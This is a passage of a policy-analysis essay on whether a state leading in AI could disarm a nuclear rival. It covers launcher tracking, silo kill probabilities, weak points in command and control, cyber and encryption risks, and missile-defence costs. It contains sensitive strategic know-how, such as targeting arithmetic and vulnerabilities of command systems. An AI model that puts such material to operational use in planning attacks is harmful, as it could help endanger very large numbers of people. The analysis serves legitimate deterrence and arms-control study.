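| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 km² | About 710 |
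| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | About 45 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 1 |

CSIS thought the United States could spare about 885 warheads for an attack on China. At 45 warheads per launcher, those would cover fewer than 20 launchers. But if a launcher is on a single road with no junctions, after half an hour it must still be within a 40-kilometre stretch of that road, which seven warheads would be enough to cover.

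Even under constant surveillance, a mobile launcher can move while a missile is in flight towards it. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes to arrive, long enough for a moving launcher to get almost 7 kilometres away. The attacker could fire several warheads at each launcher or build weapons that change course in flight. It would also have to assign targets very quickly. A US Air Force analysis in 1988 found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes.

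Finding a launcher among ordinary trucks is a task for image recognition. If a country has 5 million heavy trucks and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, each complete survey produces 500 false launchers. The attacker can avoid most of these errors by watching the garrisons and following each launcher as it leaves, but then it must not lose any. If the software checks each launcher every minute, with a 0.1 percent chance at each check of confusing it with another vehicle, it has a 24 percent chance of still following the right truck after a day. Cutting the error to 0.01 percent raises that to 87 percent, so modest improvements in AI could matter a lot.

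In a 2017 article, Lieber and Press used North Korea to illustrate the danger to mobile missiles. They argued that a moderate number of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where launchers are likely to be. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also concluded that the United States and others had a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. But North Korea is an easier case for an attacker than China, which is about 80 times as large, or Russia, which is about 140 times as large.

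Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's DF-31 launchers were not guaranteed to survive because the American arsenal was so large. However, Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow them persistently once China took defensive measures. The United States now has many fewer warheads, but radar satellites are much more common.

### What past launcher hunts show

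The usual evidence that mobile launchers can hide comes from the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud missile launchers, but nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile one. Long and Green think this is weak evidence about how a nuclear attack would go. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and its aircraft carried conventional bombs, so they had to locate each launcher exactly. The Iraqis also sent orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept.

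The Soviet case is closer to what an AI leader would face, though the results are mostly secret. In July 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to find mobile missiles. The National Security Agency later recorded the requirement as destroying at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. American satellites intercepted the launchers' radio traffic, and engineers began work on a stealthy drone that could watch them from inside Soviet airspace. The government cancelled the drone after the Cold War ended.

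Long and Green make a good case that these efforts had some success, but part of their evidence is censored pages and a Russian officer's summary of Western press reports. Destroying 75 percent of launchers, the programme's standard, would still leave 25 of every 100, so the aim was damage limitation, far short of a disarming strike. An AI leader would have to do much better, against crews who have since had decades to learn from Soviet mistakes.

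### How launchers can hide

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that researchers have vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assume the defender operates its launchers poorly. His qualitative model considers how space-based radar and other sensors could together track launchers whose crews know about the sensors. For instance, a crew that knows the satellites' schedule can drive between shelters when none is overhead.

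This tactic stops working when coverage becomes continuous. Drawing on later work by MacDonald, Pimpale lists several others that might not:

- Steep valleys can hide a road from radar, which looks down at an angle.
- A tunnel of fine metal mesh over a road blocks radar waves, and a layer of cloth hides the truck from cameras.
- Jammers can drown out a satellite's radar or create false echoes, though they reveal their own positions.
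- Decoy trucks can multiply the number of targets.

Pimpale thinks a defender could do all this within months, so an attacker would gain most by developing its sensors in secret. The attacker could also look for new clues, such as exhaust gas leaking from a mesh tunnel. The defender might respond by sealing the tunnels or running its launchers on electricity, at growing expense.

An attacker can also destroy a tunnel network without knowing where the launchers are inside it. If the network is 480 kilometres long and one warhead destroys everything along 6 kilometres, 80 warheads would destroy all of it, however many launchers it held. Concentrating the force in tunnels therefore gives up much of the advantage of mobility. Decoys spread over ordinary roads avoid this problem. If 100 launchers travel with 400 convincing copies, the attacker has to follow and destroy 500 vehicles or learn to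 tell them apart.

Attacking the satellites is quicker than building tunnels. Their orbits are predictable, and a rival could dazzle their cameras or shoot some down. But a network of hundreds could survive losses better than today's small groups, and attacking it in a crisis might provoke the strike the rival feared. A state that believed its launchers were about to be destroyed anyway might still see attacking the satellites as the safer choice.

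AI can also help a defender hide launchers on land. Researchers have used printed patterns to hide cars from software that searches aerial images, and a defender with its own image-recognition system could test camouflage before using it. The defender could also use AI to plan routes that keep launchers among similar trucks, and to make decoys stop, refuel and take shelter like real launchers. It wouldn't need the best AI in the world to do this, but it would need to know roughly how the attacker's system works, because a pattern that works against one detector may not work against another.

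Crews that never transmit by radio are much harder to locate, but a government that relies on landlines or couriers can't reach them quickly after an attack. It would have to let officers fire on their own authority or accept a slow response. Long and Green point out that a slow response gives the attacker more time to send aircraft and drones after the launchers it missed.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate launchers or submarines reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The state could lose that confidence before the technology worked, while its forces were still well hidden, because the attacker would have strong reason to keep the technology's true performance secret.

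## Destroying silos and command systems before retaliation is ordered

A missile in a silo can't hide or move. Against an accurate attacker, it survives only if it is launched before the enemy's warheads land, so its owner has to detect the attack, decide whether to launch and get the order through within minutes. A leader in AI could try to strike faster than that, or slow the response by interfering with the command system. Submarines and mobile launchers also need orders, but they can wait much longer for them.

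### Thirty minutes or ten

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale estimates that one fired from a submarine near the coast, on an unusually low and flat path, could hit a target 3,000 kilometres inland in 10 minutes. During the flight, the defender has to detect the attack, assess it, send the order to retaliate and carry it out, and each step depends on the one before.

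The timetable below is only an illustration. It uses Pimpale's flight times and assumes leaders take 5 minutes to decide, crews take 3 to receive and verify the order, and the missiles take 3 more to launch and fly clear.

| Step | Minutes after launch: missiles from another continent | Minutes after launch: missiles from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the engines | 1 | 1 |
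| Radar confirms the attack | 15 | 4 |
| Leaders order retaliation | 20 | 9 |
| Crews have verified the order | 23 | 12 |
| Defender's missiles are clear of their silos | 26 | 15 |
| Attacker's warheads land | 30 | 10 |

The defender would get its missiles clear with four minutes to spare in the intercontinental attack, but five minutes too late in the submarine attack. Acting on the satellite warning alone would save three minutes, so the missiles would still be two minutes late.

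Five minutes is also very little time to decide on nuclear war. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15. If they started deliberating at the first satellite warning of an intercontinental attack, their missiles would get away after 22 minutes, or after 36 if they waited for radar. In *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of American nuclear command, Hays explains that the United States wants two independent kinds of sensor to agree before it trusts a warning, which reduces false alarms but takes time.

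Relying on submarines limits how many warheads the attacker can use. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea, carrying roughly 800 warheads in total. Aiming two warheads at each of China's expected 350 new silos would require nearly the whole patrolling fleet to be off China's coast at once.

Adding land-based missiles creates a timing problem. In the attack on Russia that Lieber and Press modelled, these missiles arrive a few minutes after the first wave. To do that, they would have to take off about 15 minutes before nearby submarines fired, in view of Russia's warning satellites. If all the missiles were launched together instead, Russia would have about 20 minutes to launch from any silo that the submarines missed.

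Weapons already in orbit could strike with almost no warning. Pimpale thinks an attacker might disguise them as ordinary satellites, but the Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and a rival that discovered them would probably go on alert.

### Whether the defender would launch on warning

American policy permits launch on warning but does not commit to it. A 1981 directive said the United States would not rely on firing missiles before an attack had landed, though it might launch its bombers, which it could recall. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. According to Hays, the government now keeps its intentions deliberately vague.

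The Soviet Union mostly planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. It had no territory close to American missile fields, so its radars gave less warning than the American radars in Greenland and Britain. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a massive air or space attack is crossing its border, and a Chinese military text describes firing before the enemy's warheads land. Still, Pimpale suspects that all three countries would probably wait for at least one explosion.

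A country that waits before ordering retaliation could lose most of its silos. Russia and the United States can withstand that loss better than China can, because more of their other weapons would probably survive. But an attacker that counted on its rival to wait would be guessing what a few frightened people would do in ten minutes, and it could lose its own cities if it guessed wrong.

### Accuracy, yield and civilian deaths

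A silo is a reinforced shaft that can withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. The distance R from which a warhead can destroy it grows only with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, or yield, so doubling the distance takes eight times the yield. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads land. The chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is roughly

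P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Halving the CEP therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Suppose a 500-kiloton warhead can destroy a particular silo from 250 metres away. By the cube-root rule, a 5-kiloton warhead has to land within 54 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton one within 21 metres.

| Yield | CEP 200 m | CEP 100 m | CEP 50 m | CEP 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kilotons | 66% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
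| 5 kilotons | 5% | 18% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 1% | 3% | 12% | 75% |

Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale argues that a 5-kiloton warhead would be enough to destroy a silo if the missile had a circular error probable (CEP) of 50 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead if the CEP were 10 to 15 metres. Several countries have short- and medium-range missiles accurate to 50 metres, but nobody has an intercontinental missile that accurate. Pimpale expects AI to help improve accuracy because much guidance work is software and signal processing.

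A leader who would never order an attack on silos with large warheads might consider one with much smaller warheads, because it would kill fewer civilians. An attacker using large warheads against silos detonates them at ground level, which throws up radioactive dust that drifts downwind. Pimpale cites a 1986 study which estimated that an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people through the explosions and 2.2 million to 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale's own rough guess is that an attack with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill tens of thousands of people, mostly military personnel.

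That estimate covers the part of the attack that is easiest to make less deadly. The 1986 study estimated that blast around bomber bases, which are often near cities, would kill another 4.2 million to 6.7 million people. Small warheads also work poorly against a submarine or truck whose position the attacker knows only roughly, because covering the area takes either large explosions or a great many small ones.

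Small warheads also leave less room for error. If each 0.3-kiloton warhead has the table's 75 percent chance of destroying a silo, one per silo would leave about 88 of 350 intact, and two would leave about 22. To combine near-certain destruction with low fallout, the attacker would need 5-kiloton warheads with a CEP of about 15 metres, more than three times as accurate as the missiles Pimpale mentions.

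The defender also can't tell how powerful a warhead is while it is in flight, so it might respond as if the attack were all-out. Pimpale's best answer is that leaders who had lost most of their weapons but still had their cities would have good reason to negotiate, because firing a few surviving missiles would invite the destruction of everything they had left. This reasoning could well persuade a cautious government, but the attacker would have to rely on it before knowing how many weapons had survived.

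### How an order reaches the weapons

Nuclear command and control (NC3) consists of the sensors, decision procedures and communications that leaders rely on to order the use of nuclear weapons. It has to get a genuine order through even during an attack and stop anyone from using a weapon without one.

An American president can give the order from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from an E-4B, a flying command post. The president proves his identity with codes on a card, and the military then sends a short encrypted message by several routes at once. The crews check each message against sealed codes they already hold. According to Hays, if the ground stations are gone, E-6B aircraft can relay orders to submarines by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, and can launch the silo missiles remotely. A senior officer in the air can also direct nuclear operations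 under classified rules if the command posts on the ground stop working.

Each route has weaknesses. The United States has only 11 military communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit, according to Pimpale, and the large ground stations that transmit to submarines are easy to find. The relay aircraft have not flown around the clock since 1991, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground. Their transmitters are also only about a ninth as powerful as those at the ground stations. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called America's missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

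Buried cables to the silos are more robust. Pimpale points out that extra cables are cheap to lay, and that with enough of them an attacker would do better to hit the silos themselves. Silos need orders fastest, and they can also have the best lines. Submarines can wait for orders, so it matters less that their communications are the worst.

### When nobody answers

Governments have planned for the possibility that an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the commanders of missile submarines what to do if they lose all contact with Britain. Only the prime minister knows their contents. An attacker that destroyed London would still face at least one submarine whose orders the attacker didn't know. Hays says there is no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters.

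Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, the Soviet system that can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. It is reportedly housed at Kosvinsky Kamen, under about 300 metres of rock. Pimpale thinks a specialised nuclear weapon could reach that depth, but a bomber would have to carry existing designs deep into defended territory. Past American presidents delegated some launch authority to military commanders, but the present arrangements are secret.

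These fallbacks take time because someone must first confirm that the leaders are dead. Pimpale guesses that killing them would delay retaliation by about 10 minutes, but elsewhere in the same essay puts the delay at tens of minutes or more. Nobody outside these governments has a sound basis for either figure.

Even a ten-minute delay could be disastrous for silos. In the timetable above, the defender had four minutes to spare against an intercontinental attack, so its missiles would still be in the ground when the warheads arrived. A delay of ten minutes or even a day makes little difference to a hidden submarine, because its missiles will still reach the attacker's cities whenever the captain receives an order or acts on a letter.

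In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani said that disabling command and control was one of three broad ways to undermine a second strike. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that the effect would be temporary, so an attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. His argument is convincing for submarines but less so for silos, where a short interruption while the attacker's missiles are in flight might be enough. A longer interruption would also give the attacker more time to hunt for mobile launchers.

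Killing the leaders may also leave an attacker that wants concessions with nobody who has the authority to surrender. A nuclear explosion in a capital would kill so many people that it would defeat the purpose of using small warheads elsewhere.

### Hacking command systems

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. They think the systems that transmit launch orders are a more plausible target. Governments largely isolate ("air-gap") those systems from outside networks too, and Fearon expects them to do so more strictly as the threat grows.

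Keeping computers off the internet did not stop the Stuxnet malware from damaging Iranian uranium centrifuges. The United States is also replacing analogue parts of its command system with digital ones, which Hays warns will bring new vulnerabilities.

An attacker still couldn't know whether its malware would work. It could test the malware on a copy of the rival's system, but the copy might differ from the original in some way that mattered, and probing the original would risk discovery. The rival could then fix the flaw, and might put its forces on alert. Even successfully installed malware could stop working after a routine equipment change, and the attacker might not notice until the day of the strike. The malware would also be of little use for compellence, because proving that it existed would help the rival remove it.

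AI has made it much easier to do the parts of this work that an attacker can do at home. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A government with much stronger models might find flaws in military software that its developers had missed for decades.

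The evidence so far on AI hacking comes mostly from software that the models could examine and attack repeatedly. An attacker would have few chances to examine a nuclear command system and perhaps only one to attack it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened.

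Fearon adds that widespread hacking should make every government less sure that its own complicated operations, including a first strike, will work. An AI leader might escape this problem if it could find and remove intruders from its own networks while its rivals couldn't. It would gain this advantage without having to test anything on its rivals' nuclear systems.

### Encryption and the findings of December 2026

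Some nuclear orders have to travel by radio, where an enemy can listen or try to send a false message. Fearon thinks there are probably ways to make these links impenetrable. In Kreps and colleagues, he gives the example of combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that both sender and receiver hold.

The encryption half of that proposal now looks less certain. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered flaws in some of the methods used to secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They didn't name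 the affected methods or mention nuclear systems.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had told operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its advice centred on public-key methods, which let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the advice to Anthropic's research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found are unrelated to that research. The research doesn't break the new standards in practice, but it has left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

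None of this shows that nuclear orders depend on the affected mathematics, and random code tables don't depend on it. If the codes are truly random, secret and never reused, an attacker can't work out the next one, however good its computers or mathematicians are. A launch order is short, so a submarine can easily carry all the codes it needs. An attacker would have to steal the tables or recruit someone with access to them.

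Fearon's suggestion therefore works fairly well for the launch order. It helps less with warning data, video conferences and routine military traffic, which involve far too much information for printed tables. A hidden flaw in the encryption used for these could reveal where launchers were going or make leaders doubt their sensors. No form of encryption can stop an enemy from jamming a signal or destroying a transmitter.

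Such a discovery could be valuable to an AI leader if kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found before telling the public. A government could keep a similar finding to itself and read its rivals' messages until they happened to change encryption methods. Replacing cryptography takes time even for those who know about the problem. The two companies expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Otto reports that US federal agencies have until 2030.

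### The risk of accidental war

A state that fears for its silos or its command system can promise to fire sooner or let more people give the order. Both measures make a disarming strike harder, but they also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

Warning systems have raised false alarms for several reasons. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American radars, and commanders at first suspected Soviet jamming. In another case, which Pimpale dates to 1980, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report hundreds of incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned that there were no missiles. Accounts differ on whether a training tape or a faulty computer chip caused the alarm.

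Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, and a government that launches on warning would fire by mistake in one case out of fifty. The risk of accidental war is then 0.2 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over fifty years. If an accidental war would be as bad as one begun by a deliberate attack, launching on warning makes sense only if it reduces the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. It may well not do so in quiet times, but a government that believed an AI leader could soon disarm it might judge differently.

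Delegating launch authority removes the risk that a single assassination prevents retaliation, but it gives more officers the chance to misread a situation or act on their own. Goldstein and Salib also expect some states to consider systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. A broken transmitter could then start a war, and an enemy that could forge the signal could disable the deterrent. These systems would therefore depend heavily on cryptography that AI may weaken.

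Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, as Shanahan notes. If their successors keep to it, the agreement rules out full automation, but it still allows shorter deadlines and wider delegation. AI might ease some of the pressure by making warning data clearer, which Hays thinks could give leaders more time to confer. It could also mislead them if an enemy tampered with the data.

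A country that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait for proof before acting on a doubtful warning. If it came to believe that AI had let an enemy find them, it would have to treat the same warning as possibly its last chance to fire.

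## Missile defense against the surviving weapons

Even an attacker that hit every silo, garrison and port in time would probably miss something, most likely a submarine at sea. Missile defence could shoot down whatever the rival still fired. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would not be viable without it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a rival with 400 targets, each surviving target fires one missile and the defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others.

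| Chance that the strike destroys each target | Chance that nothing lands, without defence | Chance that nothing lands, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| No strike at all | None | About 1 in 800 million |
| 95% | About 1 in 800 million | 37% |
| 99% | 2% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 67% | 98% |

A missile defence that would be useless against the full arsenal could raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 2 percent to 82 percent if it faced only the surviving weapons. Pimpale also considers a shield against an intact arsenal implausible, even with AI, and asks only whether one could defend against a weakened retaliation.

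### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston. A defender can try to stop it during three phases of its flight, according to the American Physical Society's 2025 study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*.

| Phase | Duration | What helps the defender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | About 3–5 minutes | Bright exhaust, and all the warheads still on one missile | An interceptor must already be close by |
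| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | Time for several shots, and one base can protect a whole country | Decoys |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air resistance strips away light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

Decoys work in midcourse because space has no air to slow them, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A missile can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The defender's kill vehicle destroys a warhead by crashing into it, but its sensors can detect the objects only as points of light until the last few seconds. The rival could also explode a warhead in space to block radar. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of ionised gas over 400 kilometres wide, which the main American tracking radars could not penetrate.

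AI could combine radar and infrared measurements to detect small differences between a balloon and a warhead. But it can't recover information that the sensors never collected, and if a warhead is hidden in one of thirty identical balloons, that balloon may look just like the other twenty-nine. Pimpale proposes hitting each object with a laser pulse, though nobody has fielded such a system. The pulse would vaporise a little of the surface, and the recoil would push a light balloon off course while hardly moving a warhead.

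Terminal defence avoids most of the decoy problem but leaves almost no time to intercept. The American Sprint missile of the 1960s and 1970s accelerated at about 100 g, but its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries.

Boost-phase defence matters most against a submarine. Suppose one survives with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, and every attempt to stop a missile or a warhead works 95 percent of the time. Attacking the 16 missiles during boost would stop them all 44 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for attacking only the 64 warheads after their release. Using both layers raises the chance of stopping every warhead to 86 percent.

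### What 44 interceptors could stop

The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles works in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and they hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55 percent. The American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five at each object. With four, the chance of stopping a warhead is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.959

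According to Pimpale, the 97 percent success rate that Donald Trump quoted in 2017 comes from this kind of multiplication. With four interceptors per warhead, the system can engage 11 warheads. It has a 95.9 percent chance of stopping each one, so the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 percent.

Now suppose each warhead travels with decoys that the defender can't distinguish from it, and the defender spreads its 44 interceptors evenly over all the warheads and decoys.

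| Decoys per warhead | Objects | Interceptors per object | Chance of stopping all 11 warheads | Average number of warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 63% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | About 1 in 700 | 5 |
| 9 | 110 | Fewer than one | Practically none | 8.6 |

If the defender insisted on four interceptors per object, a single warhead with ten good decoys would use up all 44.

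A flaw shared by all the interceptors would change these odds, as a shared flaw would for a first strike. With no decoys, and if each shot succeeds or fails independently, doubling the interceptors to 88 raises the chance of stopping all 11 warheads from 63 to 98 percent. If a single flaw caused all the failures, the chance would be 55 percent regardless of how many interceptors the defender had.

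The 55 percent figure is probably too high. Only two tests used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental missiles, and none involved several missiles at once. In every successful test, the target was brightly sunlit against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and testers programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance.

Defences have done better in war, but against easier targets. In April 2024, Israel and its partners stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the Iranian ballistic missiles that stayed on course. Those missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead, and Iran had given advance warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that such successes do not show that a national shield would work. Even if a defence had an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of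 stopping all 11 would be about 9 percent.

### Why a shield in space needs so many interceptors

Interceptors launched from ships, aircraft or land bases are often too far from a launch site to reach a missile while its engines burn. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but they can't stay there, because each circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it.

The American Physical Society's study calculates that a defender would need about 400 satellites carrying interceptors to have at least one within reach of a North Korean Hwasong-15 at all times. The liquid-fuelled missile burns for nearly five minutes. In that time, an interceptor with a top speed of 4 kilometres a second could leave its satellite 65 seconds after the launch and reach the missile from about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers less than 1 percent of the area the satellites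 fly over, so nearly all of them are out of range at any given moment.

The newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds. That leaves an interceptor roughly 120 seconds to fly instead of 220, and the interceptor spends the first 40 picking up speed, so it gets about half as far. Each interceptor can then cover only about a quarter of the area, and the number needed rises fourfold to 1,600.

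| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuelled missiles together | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

According to the study, a better choice of orbits might cut these numbers by up to half. But the numbers are too low in other ways, because they hold only if every interceptor works and if Alaska and the northernmost cities are left undefended. The orbits also stay too close to the equator for the interceptors to reach missiles fired from Russia's present launch sites.

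A rival gains most by firing quickly, because new interceptors move into range after about 200 seconds. Pimpale assumes that a submarine fires one missile a minute, which would put about four in each 200-second window. If the missiles burned like the Hwasong-18, a defender that wanted 30 seconds to decide would need about 14,400 interceptors. But in a 1991 exercise, a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes. At that pace, the defender would need more than 50,000 interceptors, even if none missed.

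### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build a shield that includes weapons in space. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for defences against missiles from any adversary. The order required large numbers of space-based interceptors to hit missiles in their boost phase, according to Stein, Lewis and Lair's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Trump said at the time that he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ended in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

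The Pentagon's current plan is more modest. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priorities were defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes meant to kill American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a two-stage plan that would link existing defences by 2028 and then add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035. In November, a Pentagon official said the goal was an initial capability in summer 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

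Testing is at an early stage. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors. The tests covered moving data from sensors to interceptors and running the propulsion systems. Flight tests begin in 2027. The Pentagon has also tested the command system several times and says the system performed very well, but has released few details.

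Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an expansive version, and another of over $6 trillion for a robust layer of space-based interceptors alone. Guetlein says outside analysts misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. Part of the gap comes from comparing a limited system over ten years with a comprehensive one over 20. Senate appropriators have asked for an independent estimate.

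The 7,800 satellites in the CBO's version of Golden Dome could engage only ten missiles launched at almost the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). That might be enough against North Korea, or against a larger power if only a few of its missiles survived a first strike.

### Whether AI could make 100,000 interceptors affordable

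Pimpale argues that an AI leader could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion. Half would go to launching them, at 1,000 kilograms per interceptor and $100 per kilogram, and half to building them at $100,000 each. Estimates for the Brilliant Pebbles project of the 1980s put each interceptor at about $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money, and Pimpale guesses that AI and mass production could eliminate most of that cost.

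This argument starts from the premise that most aerospace spending pays for intellectual work, which AI could do. Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and management, sales and legal work took 21 to 22 percent. Building and launching the rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 percent.

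If AI made the first two categories free, costs would fall by 49 to 69 percent. Pimpale's general forecast is a 90 percent cut, which would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 percent. Some of that further reduction is possible, because production includes engineering work and bought-in parts that are expensive for the same reasons. For example, the star trackers that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. A 90 percent cut is therefore conceivable, but the accounts alone support a cut of about half to two-thirds.

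The second step concerns launch prices and weight. Launching on a Falcon 9 rocket now costs about $1,600 per kilogram, and reaching $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX's much larger Starship becoming cheap to reuse. The American Physical Society's figures imply a weight of about 600 kilograms per interceptor with its supporting satellite, which is lighter than Pimpale assumes. But defensehub reports in *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* that the analyst David Wright calculated 2,490 kilograms.

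| Launch price per kg | Weight of each | Price of each | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 kg | $100,000 | $20 billion |
| $100 | 2,490 kg | $100,000 | $35 billion |
| $100 | 1,000 kg | $1 million | $110 billion |
| $1,600 | 1,000 kg | $100,000 | $170 billion |
| $1,600 | 2,490 kg | $1 million | About $500 billion |

None of these totals includes replacements. If satellites lasted five years, keeping the shield up for 20 years would multiply each total by four.

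The CBO's numbers imply a far higher price than Pimpale's $20 billion. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 percent of just over $1 trillion in acquisition costs, or roughly $90 million for each of the 7,800 positions over 20 years. At that price, 100,000 positions would cost $9 trillion. A 90 percent cut would bring this down to $900 billion, or $45 billion a year, compared with the more than $800 billion the United States spends on defence each year. Pimpale's figure is therefore very optimistic, but the argument holds without it. If AI really made military hardware ten times cheaper, a rich country could afford the shield even at the CBO's starting price.

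Midcourse interceptors might become cheaper too. Pimpale expects the price of each to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, with dozens of small kill vehicles on board, and thinks a force of them could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads apiece. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead, the defense needs 11 independent shots at each one, or 3,520 kill vehicles, for a 95 percent chance of stopping all 320. With 20 kill vehicles per interceptor, that is 176 interceptors. Nine convincing decoys per warhead would raise the number to 1,760. At Pimpale's prices, including $21 million per silo, the larger force would cost about $42 billion if the extra kill vehicles were almost free.

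So far, American interceptors have become more expensive. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that each replacement for the current interceptor will cost more than half a billion dollars, including development, and that motor problems put the replacement 18 months behind schedule. The American Physical Society accepts that commercial launch prices could make a space-based shield at least ten times cheaper, but it knows of no Pentagon programme that has achieved such savings across a whole system.

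Time may be a tighter limit than money. Pimpale allows three to five years for construction, while the American Physical Society thinks a space-based system would take a decade or more. Building 100,000 interceptors in four years means finishing almost 70 a day. Together they would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so a rocket that lifted 100 tonnes would have to fly about five times a week for all four years. Pimpale concedes that factories and launches would determine how fast the system could be built, and that mass production relies on practical know-how that AI may not have. AI that had learned to run factories could speed up construction, but nobody has shown this at close to the necessary scale.

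### What cheaper interceptors would not solve

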